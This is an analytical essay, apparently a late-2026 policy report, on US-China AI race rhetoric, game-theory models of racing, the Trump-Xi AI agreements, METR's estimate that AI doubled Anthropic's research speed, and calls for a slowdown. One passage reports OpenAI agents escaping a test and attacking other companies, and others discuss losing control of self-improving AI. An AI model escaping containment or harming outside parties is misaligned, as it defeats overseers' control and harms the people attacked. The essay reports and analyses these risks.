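| April 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook | Restricting uses such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese companies | Lighter regulation |
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google | China's plans and progress should worry all Americans | Five times the Pentagon's AI budget, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
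| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness* | China will wake up to AGI, and the free world's survival is at stake | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power supply |
| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress | The United States must race to AGI | A "Manhattan Project-like program" |
| July 2025 | The White House, in its AI Action Plan | The United States is in a race for global dominance in AI | Fewer rules, faster building of data centres, more government purchases of AI |

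Most of these people stood to gain if others believed them. Zuckerberg was facing senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data. The 2021 commission drew many of its members from the industry that would receive the extra money. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in chips, energy and data centres. The investment suggests he believes his forecast, but the fund profits if Americans spend heavily on computing whether or not China is racing. Defence contractors made the claim to investors too. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, told Wall Street analysts in February 2025 that America was in "an AI arms race" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*).

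The commission's November 2024 proposal was the most drastic and had the least evidence behind it. Its 793-page report discussed AGI only where it recommended a race to build it, and referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which has never existed. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who has also advised the head of Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report contained nothing to support this.

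Some officials believed the United States was in an AI race with China. In January 2025 Axios reported that President Biden's senior officials had said bluntly in private briefings that they calculated every move to keep China from winning it. They were not speaking for publication, so they had less reason to exaggerate than a company seeking a contract.

The Biden and Trump administrations have used the claim that America is in a race with China to justify nearly opposite policies on chip sales. Biden's officials thought AGI might be close and tried to deny China the chips to build it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, who ran Trump's AI policy, argues that America wins if the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, agrees with him.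 Because the claim has been used to support both banning and encouraging these sales, it cannot by itself have determined either government's policy.

### What Beijing was trying to do

China's most comprehensive AI plan is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council detailed in August 2025. Officials are to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. This measure is very loose, since a phone with a built-in assistant might count as much as software that runs a factory. According to Transformer, the plan contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence.

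Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that Communist Party leaders ask what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals over the next five years, and that they took much the same approach six years earlier. Transformer also found no concerted effort to bring China's computing power under central control, which a state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke concluded in The Wire China that China was not racing towards AGI and that the real race was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification.

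There is also significant evidence that China is pursuing advanced AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment in AI. Xi Jinping called on the country to occupy the high ground in AI as early as 2018, and told the Politburo in April 2025 that it was a strategic technology. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to the American idea of AGI, but the promise still suggests interest in the technology.

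Chinese models also follow American ones closely. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026) add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities through 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such efforts suggest that these companies want to be near the front, whatever the Chinese government wants.

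On balance, the evidence is fairly strong that the Chinese state was not sprinting towards superintelligence when American commissions and investors said it was. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still reported no clear sign that such a sprint had begun. But much of this case rests on public documents and a small circle of writers. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the piece in The Wire China. A secret programme is also possible. Satellites could show that missile silos were missing, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what is being trained inside.

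China may have focused on adoption by choice or because it had no alternative. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on ever-larger models would make little sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is the main reason, American export controls may have helped keep China out of the race that American officials feared, making their forecast partly self-defeating. But the 2017 plan treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth five years before the main controls. Both explanations are probably true, and nobody knows what Beijing would do with unlimited chips.

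### Whether China changed course

There is little sign that Chinese policy moved towards AGI after the calls for a sprint in 2024, which suggests that American talk did not turn China in that direction. The Politburo had already said in April 2023 that it attached importance to general AI, so the phrase in the 2026 plan was not new. The government first announced AI+ in March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner's essay. The detailed version, published a month after the White House declared a race for dominance, was still about adoption.

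China's policy on chips has changed more clearly. In October 2022 Biden's government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and Xi has since pressed the country to master chips and basic software. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy. He said the Chinese were building their own, though he thought they were many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The race claim contributed to this change because it was one motive for the controls, but Chinese planners were responding more to the loss of supplies than to anything Americans had said. China had also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

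Talk of a race may have had a more direct effect on the argument inside China. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but if it is typical, the claim weakened those in China who opposed moving fast, much as resignation does in the two-firm model.

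Chinese commentators have also begun to talk of winning. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September 2026 summit, state media and others suggested Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American restrictions, and thought these would only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient.

### A fiction that might come true

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, expands on the concern about race rhetoric that he and Stephen Cave raised in a 2018 paper. He thinks that the story of a Chinese sprint for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Some of them believe it, and others may be exaggerating deliberately. The danger is that if American leaders say they are racing for permanent superiority, and restrict chips and abandon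 safety rules to win, Chinese leaders may reasonably decide that they have to compete. Americans would then point to the Chinese programme as proof that they were right.

Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", in effect a self-fulfilling prophecy. They connect it to the security dilemma in international relations, the pattern in Merton's example of two nations that arm against each other. Contributors to a 2026 collection of Cambridge essays similarly think the power of the framing depends less on its accuracy than on its ability to fulfil itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

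Supporters of competing point out that China has not needed American talk to see that AI matters. Aschenbrenner expected China to take AI seriously once the systems became impressive enough. DeepSeek seems to have learned what was possible from o1 itself, which showed competitors that reasoning models worked and where to direct their effort. If China is reacting to American products rather than speeches, toning down the speeches would change little. The historian Niall Ferguson, who has no obvious stake in AI sales, also treats the race between the two powers as real. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes it as barely controlled, with only money and physical limits to slow it.

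This answers the claim that talk alone creates a race, but not the narrower claim that talk affects what kind of race it becomes. Two countries can compete over chips and exports for decades without either believing that the other is months away from permanent military supremacy. That belief is much more likely than such competition to make someone reckless.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant advocates of racing that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that these same assumptions make racing disastrous.

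A state that expects a rival's project to cancel out its nuclear weapons has good reason to attack the data centres, or steal the model, before the project succeeds. A system that could overwhelm any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. The sudden progress that makes the advantage decisive also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. The few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions as easily as they could a foreign army, so an American victory might end the democracy that the project set out to defend.

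For these reasons Katzke and Futerman think governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In their example, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0.

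Let p be the chance that the rival is racing. Holding back is then worth 10(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p, so racing is better only if p is above 8/9, or about 89%. On these numbers, a race claim would do harm only if it made people almost certain that the rival was racing. But the threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If that outcome is worth −90 instead of 0, racing is better once p passes about 8%. Aschenbrenner and Katzke could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they disagreed only about how bad it is to be left behind.

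Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build one. A credible agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision, which is their argument for verification. An unfounded claim about Chinese plans can therefore also do damage, by raising an estimate that should be based on intelligence gathering.

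Parts of this argument have good replies. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless, although they think a visible explosion in AI abilities could change that. Katzke and Futerman also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, so that inspectors could verify that none existed. That looks much less plausible in 2026, when the models that companies sell to write software also help to design their successors. And if AI brings a gradual advantage instead of a decisive one, losing would be bearable, so the trap would disappear, along with most of the reason to race.

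Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a country two years ahead of its rival can use one of those years to make its systems safe, whereas a country level with its rival can't. Rendall and colleagues reply that someone would have to decide to use the lead this way, and that Trump's government has shown little interest in doing so. Katzke and Futerman make a more fundamental objection, that a lead large enough to provide a comfortable margin is also large enough to frighten a nuclear-armed rival into sabotage.

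### Loosening the rules on both sides

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is about what governments give up in the name of the race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the bargain of removing safety rules now, winning, and imposing rules later from a position of strength. The bargain makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down, and the speed gained is worth more to national security than the protection lost.

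Abiri thinks all three assumptions are wrong. The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country may give up permanent safeguards for an advantage that lasts less than a year. Clear rules can also help companies, which invest more readily when they know what they are liable for. Weaker oversight makes it easier for anyone, including a hostile state, to use the models to spread disinformation or develop biological weapons.

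The figures on the gap are less decisive than they look, because they come from a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Two models can score almost equally in such a ranking while one is much better at difficult work. A lead of months could also matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader would then pull away. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, since hardware and electricity would still limit progress, but they concede that leads in some technologies, such as the most advanced chipmaking machines, have lasted for decades.

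But the speed of Chinese copying weakens the case for deregulation in another way. If Chinese developers advance partly by following American ones, slower American progress would slow them too, and caution would shrink the American lead less than its opponents say. This argument fails if Chinese developers can now make the main discoveries themselves. DeepSeek's rapid answer to o1 shows only that they follow quickly.

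Abiri's title also implies that both countries are deregulating, but the evidence for China is thin. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance and removed an unrealistic demand that output be accurate. It kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and political censorship. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer the motives from public statements, and a wish to help a young industry would explain the change without any race. Since then China has proposed an AI safety oversight system and launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

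### What Americans prefer

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published the next year as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned people to read different arguments about an AI arms race with China. Some read the case for staying ahead, others a warning about war or an appeal to humanity's common interests. On average, people mildly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race, even if that meant giving up some of its advantage. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, and most people did not seem to see the policies as conflicting. Those who had read about the risk of war leaned more towards cooperation than towards investment.

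Respondents to more recent polls have had to choose between caution and speed. Gallup ran one in the spring of 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded after his commission closed. 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint, 64% said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. The Gallup result is more persuasive because the think tank had argued for years that America must outcompete China.

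Neither poll tested the race claim directly. Respondents chose between safety and speed, whereas companies describe the choice as one between speed and Chinese dominance. Some of the 80% might change their answer if the choice were put that way. A study using Zhang and Dafoe's design, with a modern message and a forced choice, would show how many.

### What the claim changed

The chip controls of October 2022 are the decision most likely to have depended on the claim of a race. Officials who believed in the race wrote them, and at least one of the people behind the policy, Jason Matheny, had worked for the 2021 commission. The government would probably have imposed some controls anyway to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, but perhaps not such broad ones. The claim matters less for the development of the models themselves, because American companies spend hundreds of billions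 of dollars mainly to beat each other, and most of that spending would continue if China gave up AI. The controls made the claim truer for chips, where both countries now treat self-sufficiency as a matter of security, but it hasn't yet come true for superintelligence.

The claim of a race with China often looks like a pretext for deregulation. Companies wanted fewer rules before anyone worried about Chinese AGI, as Zuckerberg's testimony shows, and Trump had promised to cut regulation generally. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, paid for a website warning Californians that a 2024 bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill, but gave other reasons. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that it was essential to beating China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The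 argument clearly failed there, though Sacks, the policy specialist, had described it as almost unbeatable in Washington, saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

The evidence on delegation is even weaker outside the Pentagon. Arbel and Tokson expect a race to push leaders into handing too much to AI agents because people are too slow, but their main example is drones in Ukraine, which armies adopted during a war. China's AI+ targets and the American Action Plan both encourage organisations to use more AI. Chinese planners say they want growth and a remedy for an ageing workforce, and would have wanted both without an American rival.

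### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May they agreed that their governments should hold talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September they set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no breakthrough but thought the working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

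The agreement in Shenzhen on 19 November dealt with handing decisions to AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader understanding on safety but gave no details. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the Shenzhen agreement extends that principle to conventional war.

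The United States and China kept competing even as they reached the agreement. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent had written earlier in the year that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. He insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but he still wanted American companies to keep their lead.

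His distinction is useful, since in the 1960s the United States also raced to build missiles without delegating the decisions about using them. An agreement like the one in Shenzhen also addresses the fear behind pre-emptive delegation, because a general who believes that the other side will keep people in charge has less reason to remove them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk calms an arms race when each side learns something from it about the other's intentions, and officials who meet regularly and report accidents to each other could learn a good deal.

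It is doubtful that they have learned much so far. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Nobody has said what counts as a major military action, or how either country would check the other's compliance. The word "involved" is also weak. In the war with Iran, a person ordered each strike while software proposed and ranked the targets, and both governments could do the same on a much larger scale without breaking the agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written agreement specifying which decisions people must make themselves, and how much time they must have to make them, would limit delegation far more than the promise from Shenzhen.

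## AI companies, automated research and warnings of a point of no return

The Shenzhen promise concerned armies, but AI companies face a similar question about their own work, because they increasingly use their models to do the research that produces the next ones. Many of them expect this to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one, faster each time. The people who forecast this in public often also decide how much research to hand over to the models, so they can help make their own forecasts come true.

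### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in California that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure how far this had gone at Anthropic. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

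METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. That may be because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

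METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

A doubling of speed does not show how much judgement the researchers have handed over. A scientist who chooses an experiment and lets software write the code has still made the decision. Code is also a poor measure of research. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, started by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, included a simple version of the problem. If half of a researcher's time goes on things other than coding, and each piece of code needs its share of that other work, even instant coding can only double the output. A much larger gain would mean AI was also doing some of the thinking, or people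 were producing code nobody needed.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The reason is plausible, but it means competition between the companies hides the best evidence of how fast they are going. Officials also kept secret the photographs that would have corrected public estimates of the missile gap.

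Anthropic had reason to give a low figure, unlike the Air Force with its missile estimates. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In August Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

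In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Investors might welcome faster progress, while readers of Anthropic's safety policy might ask what the company would now do differently.

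### The forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts. The group is best known for "AI 2027", a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The table tracks the group's view of that scenario over 2026.

| Month | What the group reported |
|---|---|
| February | Measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
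| April | Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved the even-odds date for AI that replaces a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029 |
| November | All the authors thought that such an AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |

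The February figure comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the April figure from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, hardly changed the dates.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report was the biggest single reason for the November change. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is roughly the speed-up from AI if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They then extrapolated several trends, such as the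 share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and the speed-up that staff report. Most pointed to 2027, and the slowest to mid-2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several start from the same METR estimate or from what Anthropic's own employees report. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model was wrong, because it had given the result less than a 4% chance. But the measurement could be wrong instead, since METR's own range goes down to 1.1. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this uncertainty and wrote that they had published quickly because the matter was urgent.

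Their forecast resembles a claim of inevitability, but it is conditional. They expect that an AI better at research than any person will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They want companies to pause or slow down, and then an international agreement. They hope their forecast will help bring about that slowdown and so turn out to be wrong.

A manager at a rival laboratory may instead read METR's finding as news that Anthropic has handed research to AI and doubled its speed. Other laboratories might respond as the European firms did to news about their rivals, by spending more on AI. METR's report would then hasten what its readers fear, even though the estimate was honest and nobody meant it as a race claim.

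### The promise that Anthropic dropped

By then Anthropic had already loosened one of its restraints, partly because of its rivals. Since 2023 it had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for handling catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old version the company set capability levels and the safety and security measures each required, and committed to pause if its measures fell short. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a third version, which dropped the commitment to pause. The company presented the new version as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent.

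Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to *Time* magazine. PC Gamer quotes him doubting that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation in comments to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone.

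In the two-firm model, the argument is sound for a company that would lose a lot by falling behind. But it also assumes that a pause by one leading company would not slow the others. If the others learn from the leader, as DeepSeek seems to have done, its pause might slow the whole field somewhat. A pause could also give other companies evidence they now lack that at least one rival is willing to stop.

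Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he preferred an open retreat to a silent one. He agreed with another commentator that Anthropic had stopped pretending there were limits at which it would pause alone. If that is right, Anthropic would have dropped the pledge anyway once it became hard to keep, and the talk of competitors served mainly to explain the decision.

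Anthropic did not always give in to fear of rivals. On the day it announced the new policy, Hegseth issued an ultimatum over military uses of Claude. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms that week, although it could have reasoned that competitors would accept them, as they soon did. A company can stay in the race after losing a large customer, but perhaps not after stopping training. The claim that rivals will do it anyway seems to have influenced Anthropic most when accepting it also protected the company's position.

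### Calls for everybody to slow down

Five months later, many people who accepted the same facts drew the opposite conclusion. On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives and wanted the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort. Its statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that acceleration might one day be so high that the world "will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

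Mowshowitz supported the letter with his own point-of-no-return claim, which he used as a reason to prepare. He argued that if companies and governments did not lay the groundwork for coordinating in advance, it would be too late, and they would either fail to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means.

In September Amodei went further and told CBS News that the growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). He followed this on 30 November with an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So he accepts the claim that AI is a race but wants those in it to go more slowly.

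Amodei wants the law to require developers to assess the risks of new models, including those they use only internally, and to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with nearly the access that employees have. Michael Parekh (2026), an investor who writes about AI, compares these evaluators to the examiners who supervise banks on site. Under Amodei's plan, a government agency could block the training or release of a model that had become too capable for its safeguards. His most novel proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

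This waiting period limits what companies may hand to a new model and for how long. It delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can still use the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the work done in a 90-day wait would have taken 75 days with it, so the company loses 15 days. If the new model would double the speed, the company loses 45 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is presumably when the danger of losing control is greatest.

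Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait for each model. On the same assumptions, that sets the company back between two and seven days per model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants the companies to stop, found the offer almost too small to discuss. He assumed for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, compared with roughly a year or more under the proposed law.

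The 14-day period would matter more if models began to produce their successors in days, because it would limit them to one new generation every two weeks. Otherwise, the period is mostly a trial of the procedure, which is how Amodei describes it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen it.

### Regulatory capture and the antitrust suit

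*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one, so a leading company could ask for them in order to keep competitors out.

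The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would benefit if weaker competitors faced the same fixed costs. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors did not expect the plan to hurt it. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down, and feared that others would not, would ask for the same law. As with the Hollywood writers' contract, a rule that binds every competitor removes the penalty for holding back. It would help to distinguish the two motives if we knew whether a company had given something up to show restraint before the law compelled its rivals to do the same. Anthropic has done so, but has not yet given up very much.

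AI companies that agree to slow down without a law requiring it risk being sued. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one.

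Competition law exists to stop rivals from jointly holding back a product that customers want, which is what the subscribers allege. But the same public statements could also calm a race, as messages can in Baliga and Sjöström's model, by showing that a company would hold back if it could trust its rivals. A company whose lawyers forbid it to talk about pace cannot send that message, and will more easily believe that its rivals are racing ahead. Most antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might be enough to let the companies talk.

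Legislation will be slow. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and many of them want stricter rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) favours a modest law because any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, Congress would have to agree on a law, override or persuade Trump, and set up an agency within about a year.

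### What has slowed

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" and adds that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. As a rough check based on METR's estimate, six weeks of progress at twice the old speed equals twelve weeks at the old speed. Over the past year, the same doubling gained Anthropic about a year of extra progress. The delay did not stop all of Anthropic's research, but even if it had, it would have given back less than a quarter of that gain.

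Altman said OpenAI had to pause training after its agents escaped a test and attacked other companies in July (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused training its most capable models in September. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called that day for shared limits on how far AI may exceed people's abilities, but Parekh notes that they proposed no waiting period and no role for government.

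The July pause followed a break-in, which Altman said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He had predicted an AI takeoff for years without stopping a training run for that reason. This is one case, but it suggests that an accident can do more than a forecast to slow a company down.

These pauses and delays affected when companies train models but did not reverse the delegation of research to AI. Only the 14-day wait restricts that delegation, at one company, and it began too recently for anybody to have measured its effect.

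### Telling the public that it will happen soon

Forecasters and company heads hope that warnings will also move voters, who can support laws. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in a forecast matters, in a study published as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups (UC Merced, 2025). Three groups each read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast.

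UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines for automation made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change what they wanted from government safety nets. According to ScienceBlog, the forecasts covered jobs from nursing to software engineering, but most people did not change their minds about when automation would reach them.

With about 610 people per group, a comparison of two groups would usually miss a difference of less than about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest change in support for safety nets, but probably not a large one. People in 2024 had also already heard many forecasts about AI, so another predicted date from strangers gave them little reason to reconsider.

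The result counts against two popular fears, that a near date causes panic and that it makes people give up. The near date did not cause panic, and it did not noticeably lower support for government help, which would be expected to fall if people had decided that nothing could be done. But Menon and Zhang asked about policies to soften job losses, which a person might want even after giving up on preventing them. A muted response to one forecast also doesn't mean that people are content. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs, substantial demand for government intervention, and limited knowledge of the subject.

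Researchers have tested frightening messages about climate change far more thoroughly than those about AI. In a study in *Science Advances* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested eleven kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, and willingness to share information on social media. They also gave participants a tedious task, searching screens of numbers for ones that fitted a rule, and had a tree planted for each screen completed.

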